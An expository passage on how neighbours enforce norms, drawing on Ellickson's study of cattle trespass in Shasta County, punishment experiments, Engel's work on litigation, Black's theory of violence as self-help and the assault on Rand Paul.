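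This comparison has several limitations. The experimenters made gossip free, whereas a rancher who spreads a story may lose a friend. Some participants dropped out, and the experimenters played in their place with a fixed strategy. Fines seemed to start working only in the last two rounds, so four rounds may have been too few to test them fairly. The notes also let players express approval and disapproval, so the gain may have come partly from communication of any kind.

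### False and malicious stories

Gossip works as a sanction only if the stories are mostly true. *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation* argues that explanations linking gossip to cooperation hold only if gossip carries real information and its criticism falls on the right people. Competition is one reason it might not. *Competitive gossip* (Hess and Hagen, 2021) starts from the idea that gossip may have evolved as a way to compete for scarce resources. A rancher who wants another man's grazing lease has a motive to describe that man's fences as worse than they are. *Gossip, Control and Community* (Swann, Meredith and Hughes, 2021) studies gossip as part of struggles for power and control in two urban communities.

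The reputation model shows how much damage false stories do. Suppose that an honest helper has a chance *e* of losing help because of an untrue story. He now ends up with (1 − *e*)*b* − *c*, while a refuser still gets (1 − *q*)*b*, so helping pays only if

q − e > c/b

In the fence example, if a false story hurts one honest neighbour in ten, the truth about refusers must reach more than 30 per cent of people instead of 20. If stories hurt honest neighbours as often as dishonest ones, nobody has any reason to protect his name by helping. Malicious gossip is therefore worse than ignorance, because it also takes away the reward for good behaviour.

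Wu and colleagues suggest that listeners can judge gossip by signs such as whether several sources agree. This is easier in a district like Oak Run, where a listener may have dealt with both the teller and the target for years. Agreement is weaker evidence, though, if the sources are all repeating what one person told them. The target also isn't there to correct the story.

A victim who telephones the owner before gossiping is less likely to spread a false accusation, because he hears the owner's explanation and may learn that a hunter left the gate open.

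Gossipers can still have bad motives when listeners are cautious, and motives appear to matter, as the title of *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated* indicates. In the experiment with exclusion, groups never voted out their highest contributors, but players had little to gain by lying about someone they would not meet again in that game. Neighbours who compete for land, water or influence have more to gain, so the experiment probably shows gossip working about as well as it can.

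### Neighbours who can leave

The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry gives a good account of why some people have no stake in local opinion. *Going to Court* (Merry 1979) describes her study of a housing project of 1,150 people in an East Coast port city, which she calls Dover Square and observed from March 1975 to September 1976. About 55 per cent of the residents were Chinese, 26 per cent were black, 9 per cent were white and 9 per cent were Hispanic.

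Dover Square had a stable population. Only 5 per cent of residents moved in a year, and 60 per cent of families had lived there since it opened ten years earlier. Yet neighbours had little informal control over one another. The management had deliberately mixed the ethnic groups, but friendships and family ties mostly stayed within each group, so the people next door were usually strangers. No shopkeepers or local leaders connected the groups. If a resident complained to her friends about a neighbour from another group, he wouldn't have known those friends or needed their good opinion.

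Residents who fell out with their neighbours could also withdraw and make new friends elsewhere, though they usually lost something by doing so. Merry concludes that the future of a relationship matters more than how long it has lasted. People who don't expect to need each other risk little by offending each other, and many Dover Square residents used the criminal courts against neighbours they knew.

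She contrasts this with Yngvesson's research in an isolated Atlantic fishing village. People there put up with a misbehaving insider during a long cooling-off period while they assessed what he had done, then either applied informal sanctions or slowly came to treat him as an outsider. Being treated as an outsider is a severe penalty in a village that is hard to leave, but most neighbours in Dover Square were outsiders to each other from the beginning.

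Merry's argument only partly explains Ellis, who had not left and showed no sign of leaving. A big operator may be able to stay without needing his neighbours, and if so, the gossip that works on a family with a name to protect will not work on him.

Gossip about such a man still helps the people who hear it. Players in the exclusion experiment could keep selfish partners out of their groups whether or not those partners ever reformed. Neighbours can't vote a rancher out of the district, but a newcomer who learns that Ellis's herd roams can fence his haystack, which protects the hay without changing Ellis's behaviour. The newcomer then pays for the fence, although most people in the county thought that keeping cattle in was their owner's job.

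## Retaliatory damage to property

Instead of fencing out a neighbour's cattle, a landowner can try to deter the neighbour from letting them stray. In Shasta County, landowners did this by moving, threatening, injuring or killing the animals once politeness and gossip had failed.

### From moving the animals to killing them

The mildest of these responses is for the victim to drive the stray cattle somewhere hard for their owner to reach, instead of back over the boundary. Ellickson associates this mainly with unfenced country, and two of his respondents admitted to it. The cattle may come to no harm, but their owner can lose a day finding them and bringing them home. The victim also spends a good part of a day moving them.

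A harsher response is to threaten to kill a particular animal if it ever comes back. Six landowners, about a fifth of those Ellickson interviewed, readily told him they had made such threats, and others may have done so without mentioning it. A threat takes the victim little more than a telephone call, and the animal's owner can easily prevent the killing by keeping it at home.

Owners have to believe the threat, and some clearly did. Ranchers with free-roaming herds admitted that they worried about violence to their cattle. One said he responded to complaints from ranchette owners because he was afraid they would poison or shoot his stock. A judge in a rural part of the county said that a vicious animal was likely to "disappear" if its owner didn't control it.

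Ellickson learned the identities of two people who had shot trespassing cattle. Another landowner told him about running an uncooperative neighbour's steer into a fence. A rancher said that, many years before, a bull had kept getting onto his land. He told an important law enforcement official that he wanted "to turn it into a steer", and the official replied that he would have "deaf ears" if that happened. The rancher said he then castrated the bull. According to an Oak Run resident, some people there responded to Frank Ellis's loose herds by stealing cattle from them.

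Nobody can turn these numbers into a rate. Killing a neighbour's steer was a crime, so a man who had done it had reason to keep quiet, while a man who wanted his neighbours to fear him had reason to exaggerate. An owner missing a steer might not know whether it had been shot or stolen or had died in a ravine. Ellickson's sample also leaned towards people who had suffered trespasses, so he probably heard more stories of revenge than he would have from a random sample. Nor do the figures show that people carried out one threat in three, because he doesn't say whether the two who shot cattle had made threats first.

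He nevertheless concludes that fear of physical retaliation was "undoubtedly one of the major incentives for order" in the county. Ranchers' admissions that they feared their neighbours support this, since they had nothing to gain by telling a stranger, but the admissions don't show how many strays the fear prevented. The fear also didn't restrain everyone. If people really were stealing Ellis's cattle, the thefts apparently didn't settle the matter, since his neighbours went on to campaign for a range closure.

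### Getting even

Ellickson writes that residents usually responded to a careless owner with a measured amount of self-help, "just enough to 'get even'", and thought this the most ethical response. Victims felt more justified in harming an animal if they had first given a warning. The cases also suggest that the harm should fall on whatever crossed the boundary, since all the damage people described to him was to livestock, and nobody mentioned burning a barn or slashing a tyre.

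A man who shoots a $375 yearling because it ate $30 worth of grass does more than twelve times as much damage as he suffered. The act looks more proportionate if he is also responding to earlier losses that he put up with. Thirteen visits at $30 each come to $390, so he may see the killing as getting even for the latest visit and the dozen before it.

Counting earlier losses also helps retaliation deter straying. Suppose that an owner saves $30 each time his animal feeds on the neighbour's land, and that the neighbour notices only half the visits. If the neighbour does $30 of damage each time he notices, the owner loses an average of $15 a visit and still comes out $15 ahead. The damage would have to exceed $60 for the owner to lose money by letting the animal stray. A neighbour who remembers past losses and eventually retaliates for them all at once is more likely to do that much damage.

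Shooting a neighbour's steer is a crude way to match the penalty to the offence, because the smallest penalty is a whole animal. Someone who shoots early destroys more than they have lost, and someone who waits until their losses justify it must bear many of them first. Driving the animals away is easier to adjust, since five miles is a heavier penalty than two.

Bulls are about twice as heavy as the rest of the herd and much worse tempered, and they often cross the boundary to reach cows in heat. Owners of female animals especially feared calves with the wrong pedigree. Castrating a trespassing bull is a fitting sanction because it prevents such calves and leaves the owner with an animal he can still sell for beef.

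A warning tells the owner what any later damage is for. In the token-collecting experiment of Janssen and colleagues, fines didn't change the behaviour of players who had no chance to talk, partly because they couldn't tell what they had done wrong. A rancher who was warned that his red bull would be shot if it came back will know why it was shot. A warning may also make the damage unnecessary, which matters to a victim who would rather not commit a crime.

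Harming only the animal that crossed also has practical advantages. The victim can stay on his own land, and the owner risks only the animals he has allowed to stray. But this limit does little to stop a victim who profits from the straying. Ellickson quotes the historian Daniel Boorstin on farmers in nineteenth-century Wyoming who saved the cost of a fence, waited for cattle to come in and shot enough for a winter's supply of beef. A farmer who eats the cattle has no reason to want the straying to stop, and their owner has good reason to see him as a thief.

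Maine lobster fishermen follow a similar sequence. In *The Lobster Gangs of Maine* (1988), the anthropologist James Acheson describes how men from one harbour defend an area of sea against traps from elsewhere, though they have no legal right to close it. A fisherman who finds an intruder's trap may tie a couple of half hitches round the buoy or leave the trap's door open as a warning. If the intruder keeps coming back, someone cuts the line between buoy and trap, and the trap stays on the bottom where its owner can't recover it. Because traps can be cut one at a time, fishermen can adjust the damage much more finely than a rancher with a rifle can. The cutter is hard to identify, which protects him from revenge but makes it easier for the victim to blame the wrong person.

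### What the law allows

According to Ellickson's account of the statutes and cases, California law gave the victim of a stray animal only two self-help remedies.

A landowner could use reasonable force to drive a trespassing animal off, though the distance he could drive it was less clear. In 1836 a New Hampshire court held a man liable for the deaths of eight sheep after he had driven a flock three miles away. In 1890 a Texas court found no crime where the victim of a deliberate trespass had driven cattle three or four miles.

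He could also seize the animal and hold it as security for its feed and any damage, a right that goes back to English common law. He had to look after it properly and notify the state's Director of Agriculture, and if he met certain conditions he could have it sold to pay his claim. In open range he had this right only if a "lawful fence" enclosed his land. The statute described such a fence as three tight strands of barbed wire, the top one at least four feet up, on firm posts no more than sixteen and a half feet apart.

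Killing or wounding a neighbour's animal was generally unlawful. A court convicted a Mendocino County fruit-grower of maliciously maiming animals after he shot livestock in his unfenced orchard without warning their owner. Courts have occasionally been more lenient. In 1940 an Oklahoma court held that a rancher was entitled to castrate a bull that threatened to impregnate his pure-bred cows on open range.

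| Response | What Shasta residents thought | California law |
|---|---|---|
| Driving the animal off the land | Proper | Lawful, with reasonable force |
| Driving it to a distant place | Justified after repeated trespasses | Unclear |
| Keeping it and billing the owner | Unneighbourly | Lawful, with notice; in open range, only behind a lawful fence |
| Killing or injuring it | Justified after repeated trespasses, especially after a warning | A crime |

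The last two rows show how much the law differed from local opinion. Many residents didn't know the law. Neither of the two best-informed open-range ranchers Ellickson interviewed knew that a lawful fence improved a farmer's rights, and a cattleman whose herd had often caused trouble believed nobody could ever seize a stray in open range. He also suspected that some of the people who had made threats didn't know killing the animal would be a crime.

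Seizure is a lot of trouble even for someone who knows how it works, so ignorance doesn't fully explain the preference. Beef cattle eat about 2.5 per cent of their weight a day, so a man who holds a 1,000-pound steer has to find about 25 pounds of feed for it every day until the owner pays. He also has to ask for money, which residents disliked, and he may end up in a quarrel like the one Doug Heinz got into when he seized three of Ellis's cattle.

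Some legislatures have written a version of graduated sanctions into law. A California statute of 1850 let a victim with a lawful fence recover double damages for a second offence. Nevada still had a similar rule in 1979, which applied if the animal's owner had been negligent.

Under an old common-law rule, a landowner may cut a neighbour's overhanging branches back to the boundary without going to court. He can't cross the boundary to do it, and he may have to take reasonable care not to harm the tree. In *Booska v. Patel* (1994), a California appeal court held that a man who had cut through a neighbour's pine roots on his own land still had a duty to act reasonably.

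The law is much stricter about force against people. In *Katko v. Briney* (Iowa Supreme Court, 1971), a couple whose empty farmhouse had been broken into repeatedly rigged a shotgun to fire when a bedroom door opened. It badly wounded the leg of Marvin Katko, who had come to take old bottles and fruit jars. A jury awarded him $30,000, a third of it in punitive damages, and the court upheld the award. An owner has no right to shoot someone to protect such property, and he can't set a device to do what he would have no right to do in person. The gun would have fired on anyone who opened the door, including a fireman, and nobody had warned Katko that it was there.

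Katko's case concerned the defence of property during an entry, and the law gives a private person even less room for revenge afterwards. Neighbours in Shasta County distinguished less firmly between defence and revenge. They might shoot a bull that was about to break into a pen of cows, or one that had done so the week before and was now grazing quietly, and they would probably have justified either shooting by the bull's past behaviour.

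### Experiments on costly punishment

People who retaliate give up time, money or peace of mind. Experiments on *costly punishment* test whether people will pay to make a selfish person worse off, and whether this changes how selfish people behave.

Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, put 112 students into groups of four. In each period, a player received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, so the contributor lost a net 0.6 tokens and the group gained a net 0.6.

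In half the periods, players then saw what the others had contributed and could punish them. Each punishment point removed 10 per cent of the target's earnings from that period. One point cost the punisher one token, two cost two, three cost four, and the maximum of ten cost 30.

If all four players contribute everything, each earns 32 tokens. If one keeps his 20 tokens while the other three contribute everything, he earns 44 and they earn 24 each. Each punishment point takes 4.4 tokens from him. If each of the other three gives him one point, he loses 13.2 tokens and finishes with 30.8, slightly less than he would have earned by contributing. With only two points he would finish with 35.2, so he would still gain by keeping his tokens. Three people can impose the full 13.2-token loss by spending one token each, but one person acting alone would have to spend four.

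Some players stayed in the same group for ten periods, and others moved to a new group at random after every period. All played ten periods with punishment and ten without, in an order that varied between sessions. Average contributions, out of 20 tokens, were as follows.

| Groups | All periods, no punishment | All periods, with punishment | Last period, no punishment | Last period, with punishment |
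|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Fixed | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

A player who cared only about money would never have punished anyone in a changing group, since he was unlikely to meet the target again. In a further test, nobody met the same person twice, and the results hardly changed. The experimenters suspected that anger drove the punishment, so they asked 33 other people how they would feel about a group member who contributed 2 when the rest had given between 14 and 18. The median answer was 6 on a seven-point scale of anger and annoyance, and it fell to 4 when the others had given between 3 and 7.

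Players punished larger shortfalls more heavily without being told to. Each additional token below the others' average brought a player about 0.4 more punishment points in fixed groups and about 0.24 more in changing groups. People who gave more than average received few points. In fixed groups, 89 per cent of those punished for contributing less than the full 20 tokens gave more in the next period, by an average of 4.6 tokens. The threat alone also raised contributions, which jumped in the first period after the experimenters introduced punishment halfway through a session.

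In the first period, groups with punishment earned about 40 per cent less than groups without it. Fixed groups with punishment were ahead by the fourth period, but those with changing members took until the ninth. Fines therefore benefited a group only if it lasted long enough to need few of them. Fixed groups resemble neighbours more closely, but neighbours see much less than these players, who were shown exactly what each person had given. Players also could not identify who had fined them and retaliate, as a rancher who has lost a steer may try to do.

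### The price of doing harm

In *The economics of altruistic punishment and the maintenance of cooperation*, Egas and Riedl (2008) varied both the cost of punishing and its impact on the target, using a far wider range of participants than the usual students. Cooperation held up only when punishers could impose a large loss at low cost to themselves.

The deterrence condition shows why. Let *m* be the most that a victim will spend on punishing, and let *k* be the loss he causes for each dollar he spends. The sanction *S* is then at most *k* × *m*, and the condition *p* × *S* > *g* becomes

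k > g / (p × m)

If an owner saves $30 by letting an animal stray, the chance of a response is one half, and the victim will put in $10 worth of effort, then *k*, the ratio of the owner's loss to the victim's effort, has to be more than 6 to deter the owner. Driving cattle to the far end of the valley isn't enough if it takes half a day of the victim's time and half a day of the owner's, because *k* is then only about 1.

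A bullet costs almost nothing and can destroy an animal worth $375, but the shooter also risks fines and damages. If he thinks he has a one in ten chance of losing $1,000 this way, shooting costs him $100 on average. The ratio of the owner's loss to the shooter's cost, *k*, is then below 4, without counting any revenge the owner might take. The ratio is higher if the responsible official ignores complaints. It is also higher if many neighbours agree that the owner deserved the loss, because they are less likely to report the shooter.

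Fines may have had so little effect in the experiments of Janssen and of Wu partly because each unit spent took only two or three units from the target. In the game with the common project, the first point spent against a lone selfish player took away 4.4. The experiments also differed in other ways, including their length, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Whether people punish like this outside the laboratory

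In *Reciprocity* (2010), the philosopher Francesco Guala doubts that these experiments explain much about how real communities cooperate. He accepts that people in laboratories will pay to punish, but objects to the claim that the same behaviour by individuals sustains cooperation elsewhere. Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003), for example, claim in *The evolution of altruistic punishment* that both laboratory and field data suggest that people punish even those they will not meet again. Guala checked the references behind similar claims about small societies and found mostly laboratory studies, theoretical models and surveys that didn't support them.

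Guala reads the anthropology as showing that people in small societies mostly punish in ways that take little effort and carry little risk, such as ridicule, gossip and avoidance. When the anthropologist Frank Marlowe asked the Hadza of Tanzania what they did about someone lazy or stingy, the most common answer was that they moved away from him. Violence occurs, but mostly over sex, and it tends to split groups up. Guala also uses Polly Wiessner's record of 171 episodes of punishment among the Ju/'hoansi of Botswana. About three of them, or 2 per cent, involved a physical confrontation, and none led to serious injury.

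One of his cases shows how a group can punish someone without putting much burden on any one member. The Mbuti of central Africa hunt by driving animals towards a line of nets. A man named Cephu, whose place was at the edge of the line, secretly set his net in front of everyone else's and killed the first animal to come through. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull, who was there, describes how the others mocked Cephu behind his back and then called a meeting, so nobody had to face him alone. Cephu made excuses but eventually gave up the meat.

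Wiessner was more favourable to costly punishment. She estimated that punishers suffered for it in 8 per cent of the episodes, or about fourteen. Guala sets this estimate aside because it includes broken friendships and the loss of a group member who had been driven out, and he counts only material costs. That seems too strict for neighbours. A rancher who falls out with a neighbour may lose help with fences and fires, which is worth money.

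Roberts (2013) answers the puzzle differently in *When Punishment Pays*, using a model and simulations to show that when the same people deal with each other repeatedly, a punisher can gain more from the other person's improved behaviour than he loses by punishing. Suppose a bull costs a hay farmer $200 a year and getting rid of it costs him $100 in risk and trouble. After one year he is $100 better off, so he needs no public spirit to act. Other farmers whose land the bull used to visit do even better, since they take on none of the risk or trouble, but he still has enough reason to act alone. Most retaliation in Shasta County was probably of this kind. Guala's objection is therefore a strong reason not to treat the ranchers as selfless enforcers of a norm, but a much weaker reason to doubt that retaliation helped to keep cattle at home.

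The rarity of a punishment is also weak evidence that it has no effect, because people seldom have to carry out a threat that everyone believes. In Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups, most of the fining came early, and contributions stayed high afterwards. When the experimenters removed the punishment, contributions fell at once, which showed that the threat had been working. A district where nobody shoots cattle might have a very effective threat or none, and Ellickson had no district for comparison in which everyone knew that nobody would shoot.

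*Social image concerns promote cooperation more than altruistic punishment* (Grimalda, Pondorfer and Tracer, 2016) reports experiments in a foraging society, which is closer to the communities Guala has in mind, though the researchers still designed the games. Participants could punish people who didn't cooperate, build a good public image, or do both. All three arrangements raised cooperation, but average earnings rose significantly only when image alone was at stake. Punishment used up much of what people gained by cooperating more.

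## Officials, lawsuits and violence

If cattle still get into a neighbour's garden after he has telephoned their owner, complained to friends and perhaps threatened to shoot a steer, he can go to an official or a court. A few people in that position attack the owner instead.

### Complaints to officials

Half of the people who called Brad Bogue, Shasta County's Animal Control Officer, about a stray could have telephoned its owner themselves. Ellickson infers that they expected the owner to take more notice of someone in authority.

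Bogue had little authority. When an animal strayed, he would find the owner, ask him to fetch it and explain why it was in his interest to take better care of it. Bogue could impound strays only in closed range, and from 1980 to 1982 his office impounded a single animal, which had turned up within a block of the shelter. The brand inspector sometimes sent other strays to the auction yard. Robert Baker, the district attorney from 1965 to 1979, could not recall prosecuting anyone for letting cattle trespass on private land. Prosecutors did act when cattle endangered drivers, in one case after 26 telephone calls about animals on the road.

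The elected county supervisors had a better threat, because they could close the range. Cattlemen feared closure partly because they believed, with some exaggeration, that it would cost them a lot of money when a car hit a cow. In the summer of 1973 mountain cattle got into John Woodbury's alfalfa more than a dozen times, and he said he telephoned his supervisor, John Caton, each time. Seventy-two people signed a petition to close the range around Round Mountain, and that December the board approved the closure four to one.

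That closure changed the rules for every cattle owner in the area, though three herds had caused most of the anger. Cattlemen called it "Caton's Folly", and over the next decade Caton persuaded the board to reject every other closure in those foothills. An official who carries out an unpopular threat also suffers for it, which may make the next threat less believable. Caton's predecessor, Norman Wagoner, would gather the local ranchers and advise them to put pressure on the offender or risk closure. Because a closure would affect them all, they all had a reason to do so, but the tactic could work only if the offender cared what other ranchers thought.

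### Frank Ellis and Doug Heinz

Frank Ellis did not care, and he faced nearly every sanction used in the district. By 1981 his men were running two to three thousand cattle loose in the grasslands and lower foothills. He wrongly believed that in open range he could drive cattle across any unfenced land. At least eight ranchette owners had built fences solely to keep his cattle out.

Doug Heinz, a craftsman from southern California, moved to a twenty-acre ranchette about a mile from Ellis's ranch in 1978 and kept a few horses and cows behind five strands of barbed wire. In 1979 Ellis's cattle got through the wire three or four times, and Heinz telephoned Ellis, who sent men. They chased the cows round the field until they were tired enough to coax out through the fence, and they damaged the fence and never mended it. One snowy day, Ellis's men dropped hay for 200 cattle in the driveway to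 Heinz's house, and cows that had just calved frightened his small children. Heinz bought a shotgun, called the sheriff and, according to Ellis, began to talk of "dead cattle".

The next time cattle broke in, Heinz kept three of them for three months without telling Ellis. When Ellis found out and asked for them back, Heinz wanted payment for their keep. Ellis answered, "You know I'm good for it," so Heinz released the animals and sent a bill. Ellis refused to pay and called Heinz "boy" whenever Heinz brought it up.

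On 8 January 1981 Heinz filed a small claim for $750 to cover property damage, feed and boarding. Eight days later Ellis, who kept an attorney on retainer, sued Heinz for $1,500 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages, accusing him of shooting two cows on federal grazing land. Ellis also wanted money for the weight the three captive animals had lost. Heinz denied the shooting and hired an attorney, who threatened a suit for malicious prosecution if Ellis persisted with the accusation. They settled in December, and Heinz received $300 in damages and $100 for his legal fees.

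Heinz got less than half of what he had asked for, but it probably covered the feed. At 25 pounds a day each, three steers eat about 3.4 tons of hay in ninety days. At the price Larry Brennan put on the hay he had lost to Ellis's cattle, that much was worth about $145 to $280. Ellis paid nothing because his insurance company covered the settlement. In the deterrence condition, *S* was therefore close to zero for Ellis, even though the suit succeeded.

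Ellis's herds held up traffic for as long as an hour, and cars had hit his animals half a dozen times on Oak Run Road. In the spring of 1981 Caton told him that he would support closing the range unless Ellis fenced three miles of the road. Ellis promised to build the fence but did nothing all summer, and put it up only when a petition for closure was before the board. The fence may have cost him as much as $10,000, 25 times the settlement. It reassured drivers but didn't help Heinz, whose land lay between the fence and Ellis's ranch.

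Heinz had drafted the petition that autumn without consulting some of his main allies. It asked the board to close 96 square miles, and 42 people signed it. Larry Brennan, whose hay Ellis's cattle had eaten, drafted a petition to keep the range open, and 146 people signed that one. In February 1982 the board unanimously rejected Heinz's petition. Closure would have changed the law for every owner in the area to restrain Ellis, which may be why people with good reason to resent him opposed it. Ellickson also blames Heinz's temper and lack of local roots.

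The steps in this case did not follow a neat order. Months after Heinz sued Ellis, some of Heinz's allies still wanted the Cattlemen's Association to have a word with him. Nobody dated the alleged cattle thefts. One resident joked about them that Ellis should have a T-shirt made reading "Eat Ellis Beef. Everyone in Oak Run Does!" Ellis had wronged many people, and each chose his own response and when to make it, so a sanction ladder describes one patient victim better than it describes a district.

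Ellis's creditors finally stopped him. Beef prices fell, and his banks began repossessing his cattle a week or two before the hearing. Heinz moved to Redding a few days after the hearing. Ellis left the county in May, after ordering his men to destroy the fence along the road. Ellickson connects the two departures with the theory that people are more likely to turn to law and politics when they don't expect to keep dealing with each other. This fits Heinz, who had been planning his house in Redding since 1980, before he sued. But the trespasses began in 1979, so the quarrel may have helped drive him out.

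### Why hiring a lawyer counts as an escalation

Ellickson found only one other case around Oak Run and Round Mountain in which a trespass victim consulted an attorney. Tom Hailey had found Curtis McCall's salt block on his land. On his attorney's advice, he asked for compensation, and he and McCall agreed on a small payment without going to court. Hailey had taken only the salt block, so McCall had little to complain about. But Heinz had seized animals and, by Ellis's account, threatened to kill others, which gave Ellis a basis for a countersuit and both men a new grievance.

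The law favoured both victims, although both lived in open range. McCall had apparently trespassed on purpose. Ellis's cattle had broken through what looked like a lawful fence, though Heinz had weakened his claim by not reporting the seizure. Each victim had first asked the owner to put things right, and each thought the owner had lied to him. Other residents tended to call all four men things like "bad apples" and "odd ducks". Hailey spent much of his time outside the county. His family called McCall, a retired engineer, a "Texan", by which they meant an outsider without neighbourly instincts.

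People who disliked lawyers said that going to law left hard feelings and that only the lawyer made money. The second point is clear when the loss is $30 of grass, since a lawyer would cost more than that. The hard feelings are understandable because a man who hires an attorney signals that he no longer expects to settle things with his neighbour directly. He also puts more money at stake. Heinz asked for $750 and within eight days faced a demand for at least $11,500, so someone who receives a lawyer's letter has reason to worry about much more than the original damage.

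Residents were offended partly by the money itself. If a man's goat ate his neighbour's tomatoes, they thought he should help replant them, because cash was too impersonal. Paying could also annoy third parties. Bob Bosworth, the president of the Cattlemen's Association, said other cattlemen had once rebuked his father for setting a precedent by agreeing to pay a trespass victim.

### How rarely neighbours sued

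In most years nobody in Shasta County filed a private suit over trespassing livestock or the cost of boarding strays. The courts did not index cases by subject, so Ellickson relied on court files and the memories of judges and clerks. In one rural court he found no such small claims in the files for 1980. In another he found none between August 1981 and June 1982, and a clerk with eleven years in the job could remember none at all, although Heinz had filed his claim there in January 1981. Ellickson may therefore have missed a few other suits, but probably not enough to change the overall pattern.

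Insurance claims were almost as rare. Adjusters for the two companies most likely to cover such losses suggested that they received fewer than ten trespass claims a year from the whole county. In a typical claim, a ranchette owner's horse had escaped and trampled a homeowner's shrubs. Homeowners or ranchette owners made two or three claims a year against ranchers. The adjuster for the company that insured most of the ranchers could not recall a single rancher claiming for trespass damage in twenty years.

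An insurance claim costs the claimant little, and the insurer pays instead of the neighbour. If ranchers had avoided the courts only because suits cost more than the feed was worth, some would surely have filed insurance claims. The lack of such claims is therefore better evidence of a norm against claiming than the lack of lawsuits.

### Who sues, and what people think of them

Engel (1984), in *The Oven Bird's Song*, found the same dislike of lawsuits in "Sander County", a farming county in Illinois with between 20,000 and 30,000 people, and described in more detail who sues anyway. He did fieldwork there from 1978 to 1980, sampled a fifth of the civil cases filed in 1975 and 1976, interviewed the parties in 66 cases, and talked at length to 71 local observers, including farmers, ministers and a barber.

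| Type of case | Suits filed per 1,000 people a year |
|---|---|
| Contract, mostly debt collection | 13.70 |
| Family, mostly divorce | 11.74 |
| Property, mostly landlord and tenant | 3.62 |
| Personal injury | 1.45 |

These figures count formal complaints filed in the civil court, whatever the outcome. They leave out calls to the sheriff and quarrels that a mayor or minister settled. Engel sorted cases by legal type, and a suit between neighbours could fall under several headings, so the figures cannot show how often neighbours sued each other.

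Residents complained bitterly about injury suits, the rarest kind of litigation, but not about any other kind. They described people who sued over injuries as greedy and "sue happy", and resented even a minister who sued after slipping and falling at a school. Nobody complained about creditors, who filed nearly ten times as many suits. Engel attributes this difference to the value people placed on keeping promises and their belief that a careful person could avoid most injuries and ought to bear the rest.

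One farmer's wife fell down a neighbour's basement stairs because of a badly installed door. She fractured her skull, was unconscious for three days and permanently lost her sense of smell. The hospital bills came to about $2,500, of which the neighbour's insurance paid $1,000. The couple never considered asking for more, although the husband's brother was an attorney.

The people who sued were outsiders. In at least half of the fifteen injury cases in Engel's sample, the two sides lived in different counties or states, and in others they were socially distant. One plaintiff had lived in the county almost all his life, but he was a Democrat in a Republican town, of German descent among Norwegians, and a part-time tavernkeeper. A Mexican immigrant was hurt as a bystander in a bar fight, and he and his family sued the tavernkeeper because they saw no other way to recover his lost wages. A couple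 whose neighbours ignored them sued for $150,000 after a large trash container fell on their five-year-old daughter, and settled for $3,000.

Ellickson stresses that people who sue have not absorbed local norms. Engel adds that they often have no other way to make the other side listen. An established farmer can spread a story or ask a mutual friend to speak to the offender, but a newcomer has no mutual friends to ask. Heinz tried telephoning, sending a bill and recruiting allies, so his case fits Engel's account at least as well as Ellickson's.

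Residents of other American towns judged lawsuits in much the same way. In *Law and Community in Three American Towns*, Greenhouse, Yngvesson and Engel compared Sander County with towns in New England and the South. They found that people saw litigation as a sign of social decline but also valued the law as a symbol of their way of life.

### Violence as private justice

The sociologist Donald Black offers an explanation for what people do when they neither show restraint nor go to court. In *Crime as Social Control* (1983), he uses "self-help" more narrowly than this account does, to mean expressing a grievance through one-sided aggression, such as hurting someone or destroying property. He argues that much of what modern Americans class as crime closely resembles this kind of justice, though many people suppose that law replaced it in the Western world during the Middle Ages and that it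 survived mainly in societies without a state.

He argues that a man who beats up a neighbour over a debt or an insult usually thinks he is punishing a wrong, much as a judge does. If so, the theory that explains when people use the law should also explain when they use violence. People should be more violent where the law gives them less help, because someone whom the police ignore still has his grievance and has one less way to deal with it.

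The theory has some support. *Youth Violence Crime or Self-Help?* (2009) applied it to young African-American men in disadvantaged parts of New York City, and examined their view that the justice system could do little to stop violence among them. Shasta County also partly fits the theory, since officials there almost never acted against straying cattle and landowners shot some of the cattle.

Other evidence fits Black's account badly. Any Shasta victim could have filed a small claim, as Heinz did, but most preferred not to. In the Dover Square housing project that Merry studied, residents with little money took their neighbours to the criminal courts. In Sander County the pattern looks almost the reverse of what Black would expect. Injured people had poor prospects in court, because local juries distrusted them, and they mostly bore the loss. Creditors could count on public approval if they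 sued, yet Engel heard of some who had used violence to get their money, and not everyone condemned them. This evidence is thin, because Engel heard stories and did not count cases, but it suggests that people resort to force where their neighbours think the cause is just, whether or not a court is available.

The theory is also hard to test. Almost anyone who hits a neighbour can name something the neighbour did first, and his account may be an excuse he found afterwards. People who lack legal protection also tend to be poor, and either condition could lead to violence. A fair test would compare people with similar grievances and incomes but different access to the police and courts.

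### The attack on Rand Paul

The federal appeals court ruling in *United States v. Rene Boucher* (6th Cir. 2019) describes an attack in a gated community in Bowling Green, Kentucky. In November 2017, Senator Rand Paul got off his lawnmower to pick up some branches. His next-door neighbour, Rene Boucher, ran 60 yards downhill and threw himself headfirst into Paul's lower back, breaking six ribs. Paul suffered lasting lung damage and repeated pneumonia.

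The two men disagreed about whether there had been a quarrel. Paul said they had not spoken for years but might wave to each other. Boucher traced the trouble to that summer, when he trimmed branches on five of Paul's maples that had grown over the property line. Paul then left a bundle of limbs and brush at the edge of his own land, apparently in view of Boucher's house. After a few weeks Boucher went onto Paul's land and hauled it away. A second bundle appeared the following month, and he removed that too. When a third appeared, he poured petrol on it and set it alight, burning his arms, neck and face. The next day, Boucher said, he saw Paul blow leaves onto his yard and charged at him.

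Boucher told the police that it was "a property dispute that finally boiled over". He seems to have seen himself as moving from patience to clearing up the mess, then to fire and finally to assault, but none of these steps involved talking to Paul. The sentencing judge thought that Paul must have understood from the removals that Boucher disliked the brush. That is doubtful, since Paul might have supposed that a neighbour who twice removed his rubbish was being helpful. The fire was harder to misread, but Boucher attacked the next day, leaving Paul almost no time to respond.

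It is also unclear whether Paul had crossed the boundary at all before the incident with the leaves. The brush lay on his own land, and it was Boucher who crossed the boundary. No right to defend property justifies tackling someone from behind.

Black's theory only partly explains this. Boucher had a grievance and believed he was answering a wrong. But he was a doctor with two board certifications, and his lawyer told the court that he lived in the nicest neighbourhood in the county. He paid dues to a homeowners' association and could have complained to it or hired an attorney. The law may have given him no remedy against an ugly pile on another man's land, but if that puts the law "out of reach", then it is out of reach for everyone with a complaint it doesn't recognise, and the theory no longer predicts much about who will turn violent.

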